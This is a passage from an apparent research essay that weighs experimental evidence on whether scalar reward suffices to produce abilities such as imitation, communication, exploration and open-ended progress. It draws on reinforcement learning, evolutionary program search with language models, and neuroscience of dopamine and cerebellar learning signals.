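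The largest recent failure probably has a similar explanation. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, placed learners and experts in a game like Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe. CT was −0.06 for plain reward learners and −0.01 for learners with the prediction loss, both with an error of about 0.08. They conclude that existing methods are not effective at social learning in demanding worlds.

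The experiment could hardly have detected imitation, because learners that couldn't see the experts did almost as well as the experts, averaging 15.44 achievements compared with 15.84. Even a learner that matched the experts perfectly would have had a CT of only (15.84 − 15.44)/15.84 = 0.025, which is much smaller than the error. Measuring CT early in training, when the experts were still far ahead, would be more informative.

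Ye and colleagues found that agents used crafting tables built by others more than 90% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if they chose tables at random. An agent earns nothing for building a second table, so it can save wood by using whichever one is nearby. This cooperation is useful, but it doesn't require the agents to know anything about one another.

### Learning to read

Liu and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn language while learning to find the blue room in office buildings. It earned +1 for entering the room and lost 0.1 at every step. Each building had a different layout and a sign with directions such as "the second office in the third row". The agent saw the sign as an image and started with no knowledge of language. It could explore each new building once before the scored visit, so it could also find the room by checking every door instead of reading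 the sign.

The agents learned to go to the sign, read it and walk almost directly to the blue room. They correctly followed phrases that the researchers had left out of training, but did worse when a chain of directions had an unfamiliar number of steps. After training on signs with zero, one or three relative steps, they reached the right room only 37% of the time when a sign had two, such as "above the office left of" another office. They reached either that room or a neighbouring one 80% of the time, so they had understood part of the message. The signs were in English, which is as arbitrary as any other code to an agent with no language.

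Reward alone didn't produce this. An agent has no reason to visit the sign until it can use the information there, which it can't learn to do without visiting the sign. The successful algorithm, DREAM, avoids this problem with a separate objective. It gives each training building an identifying code, learns which parts of the code help in finding the room, and trains the agent to explore in ways that reveal them. The codes are a signal beyond reward, and the part of the agent that walked to the room also learned from demonstrations by a hand-written program.

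Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with three other algorithms in a version with pictures instead of words. One learned from reward alone, as the strict reading requires, and another also learned to predict its observations and rewards, as the permissive reading allows. None of the three learned to read the plans, so they checked a few of the rooms and often chose the wrong one.

The number of training buildings also mattered. DREAM read the plans when it trained on ten or more, but with only five it checked rooms instead, because a quick look at a few doors was enough to identify the building.

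According to *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers who want agents to communicate meaningfully often add supervised objectives that link what an agent sees to descriptions in language. These descriptions give the agent labels as well as reward, so the results provide little evidence for or against either reading.

### Inventing a shared code

Agents can also invent their own code. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) trained a "speaker" network and an "executor" network to communicate rules for transforming coloured grids. The speaker saw worked examples of a rule and sent eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. The executor saw only the symbols and a new grid, and had to produce the right output. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and the speaker learned only from whether the executor succeeded.

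The hardest test used new rules that combined three steps. The executor got 15.8% of these grids exactly right when training began with single steps and moved on to pairs and triples, compared with 2.3% when training mixed all the rules from the start.

In the failed runs, the speaker sent almost the same message whatever it saw. Reward learners can get stuck here because once the messages carry no information, the executor learns to ignore them, and then no change in the message can earn more reward. Starting with single steps helps because a constant message does noticeably worse there. Adding a bonus for messages that depended on what the speaker saw worked equally well, and raised the mixed runs to 15.0%. The bonus requires no outside data, but it builds in a bias towards communicating, so it counts as a prior, as does a sequence of lessons chosen by a designer.

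Several checks confirmed that the successful codes carried meaning. When Capone gave the executor a message from a different example, its share of correct grid cells fell from 81% to 36%. A new executor that had never been paired with the speaker learned to use the code and solved 11 to 12% of the new three-step rules, compared with 0.4% with shuffled messages.

The speaker also relied on a separate self-supervised objective to learn to see, which is close to what the permissive reading allows. When it had to learn to see from reward instead, its accuracy on the new rules was 1.7%, although Capone tried this only twice.

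These codes fall far short of human language. People combine words, so someone who knows "rotate" and "recolour" can understand "rotate, then recolour". In Capone's reward-trained code, the message for a pair of steps contained the message for one of its parts only 4% of the time, against about 1% by chance. The vocabulary also stopped growing at about 50 messages, although there were 239 families of rules to name, and a message identified the right family 9% of the time. Doubling the length of the messages added a few distinct messages but didn't improve identification. When Capone instead passed the executor's errors back through the symbols, which shows the speaker how to change each one, messages identified the right family 42% of the time. The executor also couldn't reply or ask questions, so there was nothing like the negotiation that Silver and colleagues expect from agents that trade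 for food.

Languages passed between people can collapse in a similar way. Capone reanalysed an experiment in which each person learned an artificial language from the previous person's answers. Within ten generations, 27 distinct words shrank to between two and five. More words survived when the experimenters removed duplicates from what each person learned. The collapse in the machine code therefore doesn't show that reward is especially bad at producing language, since a language also needs some pressure to keep its meanings distinct.

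### A weak signal or a poor world

When an ability fails to appear, reward may be insufficient, or the world may have been too poor to require it. The premium helps to separate these explanations:

| What failed to appear | Would it have earned more reward? | What made it appear |
|---|---|---|
| Following experts to hidden goals | Yes, much more | Predicting observations |
| Following experts without a penalty for mistakes | Little | Adding the penalty |
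| Copying experts in the Minecraft-like game | At most 2.5% more | Nothing yet |
| Reading plans, with algorithms other than DREAM | Yes, much more | An objective for gathering information |
| Reading plans with five buildings | Little | More buildings |
| A shared code, with all rules mixed | Yes: 15% success instead of 2% | Easier rules first, or a bonus for informative messages |

The rows with a small premium are no evidence against reward. In the other rows, the ability would have earned more reward, but the reward learner failed to acquire it. The last row shows that the reward isn't always the cause of this failure, because the same learner with the same reward succeeded once it started with easier problems. A world can fail to produce an ability because it doesn't reward that ability or because it offers no easy first step towards it.

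A tester also can't easily predict which worlds have this problem. Capone tried six more sets of rules. Most subsets of the original set led to the same collapse, but a different set never did, and none of four plausible explanations accounted for the difference. In a small pilot with language models, starting with easy rules didn't prevent the collapse either, though the bonus usually did.

A two-stage experiment could separate the explanations. The tester would train an agent with an extra signal until the ability appeared, then remove the signal and continue with reward alone. If the ability faded, the environment was not rich enough to sustain it. If the ability survived and kept earning the agent more reward, training on reward alone could maintain it but had failed to produce it.

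The tester would then use far more computation to train new agents on reward alone, in many worlds with more variety and more natural first steps towards the ability. If the agents acquired the ability in some of these worlds, the earlier failure was due to the original world. If they levelled off in every world without acquiring it, while agents with the extra signal kept succeeding, that would be strong evidence against the strict reading. If agents that also predicted their observations levelled off without it too, the result would also count against the permissive reading.

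### Changing the reward

Baker and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for the robustness claim. In one variant of hide-and-seek, hiders also earned points for eating food while hidden, and they learned to build their forts around it. In another, seekers earned points only for eating food, and hiders lost the same amount. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move, then trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to wall off the food.

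Agents still used tools after both changes, but the rewards were closely related, since each set hiders against seekers. Under a very different reward, for reaching unfamiliar situations, agents in the same kind of world moved boxes a great deal only when the designers measured novelty by the boxes' positions alone. They moved boxes much less when novelty included every detail of the world. Competition doesn't always help. In the Minecraft-like game, agents earned fewer achievements when they were rewarded for attacking one another. They also earned fewer when they all shared a reward.

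Imitation also depends on the reward. In the grid with hidden goals, cutting the penalty for a mistake from 1.5 to 0 eliminated imitation. Silver and colleagues could reply that copying no longer had an advantage, and that in a world as dangerous as the natural one, mistakes would reduce an agent's total reward under almost any reward signal. That reply is reasonable, but it needs a limit. Otherwise, a supporter could explain away any missing ability by saying that the reward didn't require it.

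In one rich world, a tester could choose ten unrelated rewards, such as collecting wood, staying near water or surviving as long as possible. For each reward, the tester would first train agents with extra signals to measure how much imitation or communication could add to the return, then train new agents on the reward alone. The robustness claim would pass a serious test if the abilities appeared under every reward where they could add a lot to the return. It would fail if they appeared under only one or two of those rewards.

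## Whether one objective keeps producing new abilities

An agent that learns from a single reward to use tools or copy experts might then learn nothing more. Silver and colleagues expect abilities to keep appearing for as long as the environment demands them, while Stanley and Lehman expect a search with a fixed objective to stall. To test these predictions, researchers need to tell whether an agent is still gaining new abilities and, if not, why it stopped.

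### Measuring open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of things it produces both novel and learnable. The sequence might be successive versions of an agent. The observer has a model that predicts later items from earlier ones, and ℓ(t, T) is its expected error on item T after seeing everything up to t. The two conditions are:

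- Novelty: however far ahead the observer looks, some still later item is harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T) for some T′ after T.
- Learnability: seeing more of the history always helps, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t′ is later than t and both come before T.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because nothing new appears once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it fails the second, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

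A tester could save a copy of an agent every month, run each copy through a large set of tests, and train a model to predict the results of later copies. In an open-ended system, the errors might look like this:

| Copies the model has seen | Error on month 4 | Error on month 5 | Error on month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Months 1 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Months 1 to 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

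The errors grow from left to right, which indicates novelty, and shrink from top to bottom, which indicates learnability. If the agent stalled, the errors in each row would stop growing.

The answer depends on the observer, so the tester should choose the prediction model and the error measure in advance. No experiment can show that progress is endless, which is why Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a time horizon. An agent could also keep changing without becoming more capable. For example, a pebble collector might arrange its pebbles in ever stranger patterns. The tester should therefore also count the unfamiliar tasks that each copy can solve but no earlier copy could.

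Under this definition, a single fixed reward can drive open-ended progress. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, as open-ended because successive versions kept finding moves that surprised experts but that they could then learn from. Its self-play training rewarded only winning. But its progress stayed within Go, where a stronger opponent always creates harder problems.

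### When the objective points the wrong way

Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive if it leads a search away from the solution. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes their standard example, a maze in which dead ends lie close to the goal.

Suppose a maze's exit is 10 metres east of a robot's starting point. One corridor runs straight towards the exit but stops at a wall 2 metres short. The only open route starts by going west, and halfway along it the robot is 15 metres from the exit. An evolutionary search tries many neural networks as the robot's controller, keeps the best and makes small random changes to them. If it scores each controller by how close the robot finishes to the exit, it will keep one that ends in the dead end, 2 metres away, and discard one that gets halfway along the open route, 15 metres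 away.

Novelty search ignores the exit. It scores a robot by the average distance from its final position x to the k nearest final positions of earlier robots:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, xₖ)]

After fifty robots have finished in the dead end, another that finishes there scores almost nothing, while a robot that turns the first corner of the western route scores well. The search keeps spreading until a robot happens to reach the exit.

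In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley reported that novelty search solved their hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, while objective search, which rewards closeness to the exit, solved it in 3 of 40. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested each method 100 times on an even more deceptive maze. Objective search and random search never solved it, novelty search solved it 48 times, and a method that rewards unexpected behaviour solved it 67 times.

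These results are strong evidence against greedy search on a misleading score, but weaker evidence against reward in general. Closeness to the exit is a poor hand-shaped reward. A reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere would not mislead the search. The difficulty would then be the long wait for a first success, as with any rare reward.

Novelty search also benefited from its designers' choice to compare robots by where they finished, which is what matters in a maze. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could keep being novel forever by wandering off in new directions. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and objective search in 2.

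A different objective may produce the same variety. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) introduces Sugar Search, which never explicitly rewards novelty but relies on the environment and the objective function to produce it. Its results were competitive with those of novelty search on the same mazes. Silver and colleagues would expect exploration to arise this way, although here too people designed the environment and the objective.

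### Go-Explore and Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, cross ropes and avoid a skull before earning the first points. DeepMind's early Atari agent scored 0. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, was designed for such games. It works as follows:

1. Shrink each screen image to a few coarse pixels, and treat all screens that then look alike as one "cell".
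2. Keep an archive with the best way found so far of reaching each cell.
3. Pick a cell, favouring those the search has seldom visited, and restore the game to that point.
4. Take random actions from there, and add any new cells or better routes to the archive.
5. Once the search has found high-scoring routes, train a neural network on them so that it can cope with random variations in the game.

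The third step prevents the agent from forgetting a promising place or dying on the way back to it. With cells based only on shrunken images, Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous record. When the researchers instead defined the cells by features they had chosen themselves (the character's position, the room, the level and the keys it held), the average rose to more than 650,000.

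The hand-chosen features therefore multiplied the score by about fifteen. Under the counting rule, they count as a prior, as does the ability to restore the game at will, which a kitchen robot doesn't have. In a later version, the agent had to return to a cell by playing, and it still averaged nearly 98,000 points with hand-chosen cells. The experiments show that reward works much better with organised exploration, but they don't show that an agent can do without reward, because every version had access to the game's score.

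### Rich worlds as the source of variety

Supporters of the reward hypothesis can answer that a maze or an Atari game contains too little to keep an agent learning. If the environment kept presenting new problems, as opponents did in hide-and-seek, an agent might not need a separate reward for novelty.

In 2021, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team tested this idea in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates terrain, objects and goals. A goal might be to stand near a purple cube or to stay out of another player's sight. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The agents earned at least some reward on every generated test task except a handful that people couldn't do either. They could also play games they had never trained on, such as capture the flag. After 30 minutes of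 further training, they mastered some complex new tasks that agents trained from scratch couldn't learn.

AdA, the 2023 successor, attempts each new task several times in a row. Its weights don't change between attempts, so it can improve only by using its memory of earlier ones. On unfamiliar tasks designed by people, it improved over a few attempts about as quickly as human players did. It explored early on and later used what it had found, although its training rewarded only success at the tasks.

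Hughes and colleagues say AdA's world has 25 billion possible task variants, yet new abilities became rarer after about a month of training. They attribute the slowdown to limited task variety and network size. Larger networks and more tasks both helped AdA generalise more widely, which supports their explanation and makes the slowdown poor evidence against the claim that scalar reward suffices.

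However, the XLand and AdA agents received a different goal with every task, whereas the squirrel and the pebble collector in the 2021 claim each have one lifelong reward. The experiments are good evidence that a scalar signal can teach broad competence when the goals vary, but they don't show that one fixed goal would have done the same.

### Who makes the tasks

AdA's training program prioritizes the tasks the agent can learn most from. Hughes and colleagues describe this kind of automatic curriculum as keeping tasks challenging but learnable. The curriculum adds no signal beyond reward if it chooses tasks using only the agent's scores. The task generator counts as part of the world if the designers fix it before they choose the tests, but as a prior if they adjust it until the desired abilities appear.

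The agent still benefits from being moved to a suitable task whenever it is ready, which is help a squirrel doesn't get. To measure the benefit, researchers could train one copy of the agent on the automatic curriculum, another on random tasks from the same generator, and a third in a single large world where it has to find the tasks itself.

POET, released in 2019, creates its tasks as it runs. It pairs simulated walking robots with obstacle courses, makes small random changes to the courses, and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also occasionally tries robots on one another's courses. A robot that learned to crouch on one course, for example, may turn out to be the best starting point for another. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET's robots eventually crossed courses that robots couldn't learn to cross through direct training.

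This supports Stanley and Lehman's view that the steps towards a solution need not resemble it, but each robot still learned from a scalar reward for crossing its course. POET shows that the order and variety of problems can matter greatly, as someone who believes in rich environments would also expect. POET can't create anything outside the designers' description of a course, so Hughes and colleagues expect progress to end once the robots can cross every possible terrain.

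### Archives of programs

Since 2025, the largest experiments in open-ended search have used language models to propose changes to computer programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is the best-known system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. A language model changes some of the better programs in a population, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. The system can therefore improve solutions to any problem where solutions can be scored automatically.

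Many such systems deliberately preserve variety. The MAP-Elites method divides an archive into cells according to features such as a program's length or type. A new item replaces an old one only if it belongs in the same cell and scores higher (*DéjàQ*, 2026), so a mediocre but unusual program can survive. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) also divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately, and it rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones.

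A good test of whether all this is necessary is to replace the archive with greedy improvement, which always works from the best program so far. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, ran this comparison on a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The language model inside the agent stays fixed, while its tools and working methods change. Each new version takes a coding test and enters the archive if it can still edit code. The chance of choosing a version as the next parent is proportional to

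1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is its test score and n is the number of working versions already derived from it. A version that scores 50% and has nine descendants of this kind gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the search is more than twice as likely to choose the weaker but unexplored version.

After 80 rounds, the best agents solved these shares of two sets of programming tasks:

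| Choice of parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any version in the archive, weighted as above | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The starting agent had solved 20% and 14%. The middle row is the fair test of greedy improvement, because the system in the bottom row has to build on its mistakes. The path to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that did worse than their parents, which a greedy search would have passed over. In three Polyglot runs, the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its advantage is probably real. But the comparison with greedy choice is small in scale, because one SWE-bench run takes about two weeks.

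Later versions have changed how the search chooses parents or what it may rewrite. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. Removing the archive lowered the median score over five runs from 0.71 to 0 at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and from 0.37 to 0.12 at designing rewards for a robot. The runs without an archive always built on the latest version, so they show that discarding good work is harmful but don't show that diversity helps. The researchers state that they have not shown unbounded improvement.

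### Greedy search catches up

Results from mathematics point the other way. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, asked a fixed language model for up to 512 changes to the best program so far, kept the best result, and repeated this. On two of three problems, their greedy method beat AlphaEvolve's published result:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|
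| Fit 26 circles into a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 |
| Erdős's minimum-overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380923 | 0.380898 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 |

On the Erdős problem, they also tried keeping several top programs, adding random or dissimilar ones, and evolving separate populations. None did significantly better than keeping only the single best one.

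*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, with 30 search methods, 12 combinations of model and problem, and 3.1 million generated programs. The most successful alternative to the baseline, greedy search, usually built on the best program but chose a random earlier one 20% of the time. Its advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of methods tested. The full archive systems modelled on AlphaEvolve ranked lowest.

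Variety may still help in some cases. Occasionally returning to older programs gave two of the models unusually good results on a problem about placing points so that no three form a small triangle. Gupta and colleagues ran each method only five times, so they could also have missed modest benefits. Lange and colleagues found that a weighted choice of parents beat greedy search on circle packing, though Beck and colleagues later got excellent results on the same problem without it.

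The two sets of results may differ because the searches change different things. A mathematical program only has to score well, and 512 attempts per round provide plenty of variety, whereas a self-modifying agent also has to be good at producing its successors. Its current test score measures that ability imperfectly, and it makes only one new version per round, so an archive should be more useful for self-modifying agents. Running the Darwin Gödel Machine with greedy choice and hundreds of proposals per round would test this explanation.

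The search method may matter less than how people formulate the problem. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave a model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring high scores. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. On one of these problems, AlphaEvolve and every method they tried had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all their methods reached 0.3482. They call current systems a "confined" form of open-ended search because people still decide where to search.

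All these systems use language models, so they fall outside both readings, but either reading would allow the archive itself. An archive needs only scores and a record of earlier attempts, and a feature such as program length adds at most a small prior. If an archive beats greedy search, that is evidence against accepting only immediate improvements in score, not against having a single objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps weaker versions because they may lead to a higher score on the same test.

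### Networks that stop learning

A learner can also stall because its neural network has lost the ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. During long training, some units may start to output zero for every input. They then receive no gradient and never recover. Weights may also grow so large that normal updates hardly change the network's behaviour, and many units may start responding almost identically.

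Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). It matters for Sutton's current programme, which depends on agents that never stop learning. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. Accuracy reached 89% on early tasks but fell to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's, although the later tasks were no harder. They found a similar decline in a simulated robot trained with reward when the friction of the ground kept changing.

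One remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a small share of the least useful units with new random ones, and networks trained this way kept learning. Other remedies keep the weights small, add a little noise to them, or reset the last layers of the network while keeping the agent's stored experience. None of these methods requires knowledge of the task, so they are part of the general learning algorithm rather than priors.

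An agent that stalls because its network has lost plasticity doesn't refute the claim that reward suffices, since a network trained on labelled images stalled too. A tester can check for this by giving a stalled agent and a newly initialised one the same unfamiliar task. If the new agent learns faster or reaches a higher level, the problem lies in the old network. Remedies for lost plasticity exist, so any long test of reward should include one from the start, and a defender of the claim shouldn't be able to blame lost plasticity for every failure.

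### Can curiosity serve reward?

The best reply to Stanley and Lehman is that an agent may explore because exploring can bring more reward later. A squirrel that investigates an unfamiliar wood may find nothing today but avoid starving next winter. AdA is some evidence for this, because it learned to experiment without a bonus for novelty. But its training included a vast number of tasks in which a few minutes of experimenting soon earned a reward. An agent facing one distant reward would not get these early rewards for experimenting.

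Designers often add curiosity by hand. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues gave an agent a bonus for seeing screens that one of its networks had not yet learned to predict. The agent averaged about 8,200 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with about 2,500 for the same kind of learner without the bonus. In *Agent-centric learning* (2025), Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues point out that an agent with such a bonus still maximises a scalar that combines outside reward and curiosity.

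That is true, but it supports only the claim that one number can train the agent. If the original reward works only after a designer adds curiosity, the choice of reward matters a great deal, which counts against the robustness claim. As with other internal rewards, the agent gets credit only for curiosity it developed itself.

A decisive experiment would train three kinds of agent in the same set of rich worlds, some of them deceptive. One would receive only a fixed reward, one the same reward plus a novelty bonus, and one only the bonus. All would have the same computation and a cure for lost plasticity. The tester would record how much of the original reward each agent collected and how many unfamiliar tasks it could solve. When the reward-only agents stalled, the tester would change one thing at a time:

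| Change that restarts progress | Likely cause of the stall |
|---|---|
| New kinds of problem in the world, with the same reward | The world had run out of demands |
| A larger or refreshed network | The learner had reached its limit |
| A novelty bonus or an archive, with nothing else changed | The agent was exploring too little under its reward |

The results would strongly support Stanley and Lehman if only the last change worked, in many worlds and with large networks, and if the agents with a bonus later collected more of the original reward. The results would strongly support Silver and colleagues if the reward-only agents began to investigate unfamiliar places even when this reduced their immediate reward, kept doing so in worlds they had never seen, and continued to gain abilities for as long as the agents with a bonus did.

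## What the brain's learning signals can and cannot show

Animals explore, remember and copy one another without a designer adding reward bonuses for these behaviors, so their brains are an obvious source of evidence on whether scalar reward suffices. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found brain cells that seem to broadcast a single number for learning from reward. Brains would be working examples of the strict reading if that number were all that trained an animal, but researchers have since found several other signals that seem to drive learning.

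### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In a model that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, the animal updates its expectation V after each reward R:

new V = V + α(R − V)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose that a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1, and that α is 0.5:

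| Trial | Expected reward | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is about −1. The model also explains blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats. Once a light fully predicts food, a rat that gets the light and a tone together learns almost nothing about the tone, because the food causes no error to learn from.

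Temporal difference learning, the method behind the formula for δ in the section on information, applies the same idea from moment to moment. After training, the error occurs at the light instead of the juice, because the light is now the first sign that juice is coming. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported this pattern in macaques in 1997 (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward. The same neurons didn't respond to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive.

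Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning. Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats when an already predicted reward would normally produce no prediction error, and the rats learned about a cue that would otherwise have been blocked.

Dopamine responses also seem to reflect the value of rewards on one subjective scale. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) compares two gambles that both pay 0.65 ml of liquid on average, one paying 0.5 or 0.8 ml and the other 0.1 or 1.2 ml. A temporal difference model that learned from the recorded dopamine responses valued the second gamble more highly, in line with the utilities inferred from the animals' choices.

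### Differences among dopamine neurons

If dopamine carried only one number, every dopamine neuron should signal the same error, apart from noise. Researchers have found at least three kinds of systematic difference between neurons.

Some neurons give more weight to good surprises than others do, so they settle on higher expectations when rewards vary. Suppose that a cue leads to 10 drops of juice or none, with equal chances. A neuron that gives good and bad surprises equal weight settles on an expectation of 5 drops. One that gives good surprises three times as much weight settles on 7.5, because 3 × (10 − 7.5) equals the shortfall of 7.5 when no juice comes. One that gives bad surprises three times as much weight settles on 2.5. If the cue always led to 5 drops, all three would settle on 5. Together, the neurons can therefore distinguish a gamble from a certain reward with the same average.

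Will Dabney and colleagues reported evidence of such a distributional code in mice in 2020. The neurons differed in the reward size at which their response changed from negative to positive, and this size was related to how heavily they weighted good surprises, according to the summary in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022). *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller, Butler and colleagues, 2024) extended the evidence to single neurons in the primate prefrontal cortex.

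Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a reward of 10 in five seconds and a reward of 6.6 in one second are both worth 5.9 now. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth 0.3 and 3.3, so an animal with both kinds of neuron can tell the two rewards apart. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. Harvard's molecular biology department reports that some neurons responded mainly to immediate outcomes, while others tracked rewards over much longer periods. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) found a similar range across the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine. The time horizons were longest in its lower part and shortest in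 its upper outer part.

The third difference is that some dopamine neurons respond more to errors about one type of reward than another, as *Reward Bases* (2024) found. The paper also cites an experiment in which food and water delivered straight to the stomach activated separate groups of neurons. An animal that learns separate values for food and water can change its behaviour as soon as it becomes thirsty by giving more weight to the water values.

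The first two differences are compatible with the strict reading, because neurons can differ in how optimistic their predictions are and how much they discount delayed rewards, yet still learn from the same stream of rewards. Separate errors for food and water are harder to reconcile with it, because a single total wouldn't show which need an animal had met.

### Errors about events and actions

Other dopamine signals don't seem to concern reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) gave 14 rats pairs of neutral cues, with no food. Cue A always came before cue B, and cue C before cue D. At first, dopamine rose at every cue. Over 12 trials, the response to B and D, which the rats could now predict, shrank faster than the response to A and C.

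The rats then learned that B led to food. When the researchers later presented A, rats with normal brain function checked the food port more than they did during C. They had learned that A leads to B before either cue was associated with food.

Costa and colleagues' results suggest, though from only six rats, that dopamine responds when a rat wrongly predicts which event will come next, as well as when it wrongly predicts reward. Reward errors alone could explain why the response to B and D returned when they reversed the order of the pairs in a second group of rats. If any noticeable event is slightly rewarding to a rat, only an unexpected cue would bring unexpected reward. But the response also returned in a third group, the six rats for which they swapped the partners so that A led to D and C led to B. Those rats expected one neutral cue and got another, which should have been about equally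 rewarding.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments that tested dopamine's causal role by activating rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned how events were related. The rats linked cues with whatever came next, whether or not it was a reward, but the cues didn't become valuable in themselves.

Dopamine can also reinforce an action that brought no reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain rose when a mouse moved towards the other side. The rise shrank as the mouse learned the task, grew again when an unfamiliar sound replaced the usual one, and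 didn't depend on the size of the reward.

This pattern fits an action prediction error, which measures how unexpected the animal's own action was:

action prediction error = 1 − probability of the action after that sound

If a mouse goes left after half of the high-pitched sounds, going left produces an action prediction error of 0.5. Once it goes left 95% of the time, the error falls to 0.05. The error strengthens the link between the sound and the action, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat that action. When Greenstreet and colleagues artificially raised dopamine in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice, the mice gradually came to favour that choice. Raising it when the outcome arrived had no such effect.

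Greenstreet and colleagues also built a computer model of the task. With action errors alone, the model learned nothing useful, because it only repeated its random choices. It learned the task with reward errors alone, and learned faster with both. Mice that lost the dopamine neurons supplying the tail of the striatum learned more slowly and reached a lower best score than normal mice. The lower score suggests that their signal does more than speed up learning, but the comparison involved only nine treated mice and five controls, on one task.

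Under the counting rule from the section on stating the claim, an action prediction error is not an extra signal, since an agent can compute it from its own behaviour. A prediction error about a neutral cue is an extra signal because it depends on what the agent observes, so only the permissive reading allows it.

### Separate instructions for separate neurons

The cerebellum helps to coordinate movement. Around 1970, David Marr and James Albus proposed that each Purkinje cell in the cerebellum receives a teaching signal through a single climbing fibre. In their theory, when a movement goes wrong, the fibre fires and weakens the connections that were active just before.

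In 1977, Peter Gilbert and Thomas Thach tested whether climbing fibres signal movement errors by recording from Purkinje cells in monkeys that had to hold a handle steady. When the load on the handle changed, climbing-fibre signals became more frequent, then returned to normal as the monkeys adapted. Later recordings of monkeys' eye movements showed that different cells receive signals about errors in different directions. Such a signal indicates which way to correct a movement, whereas a low reward indicates only that something went wrong. However, some climbing fibres in mice also respond to rewards, so error and reward signals are not completely separate.

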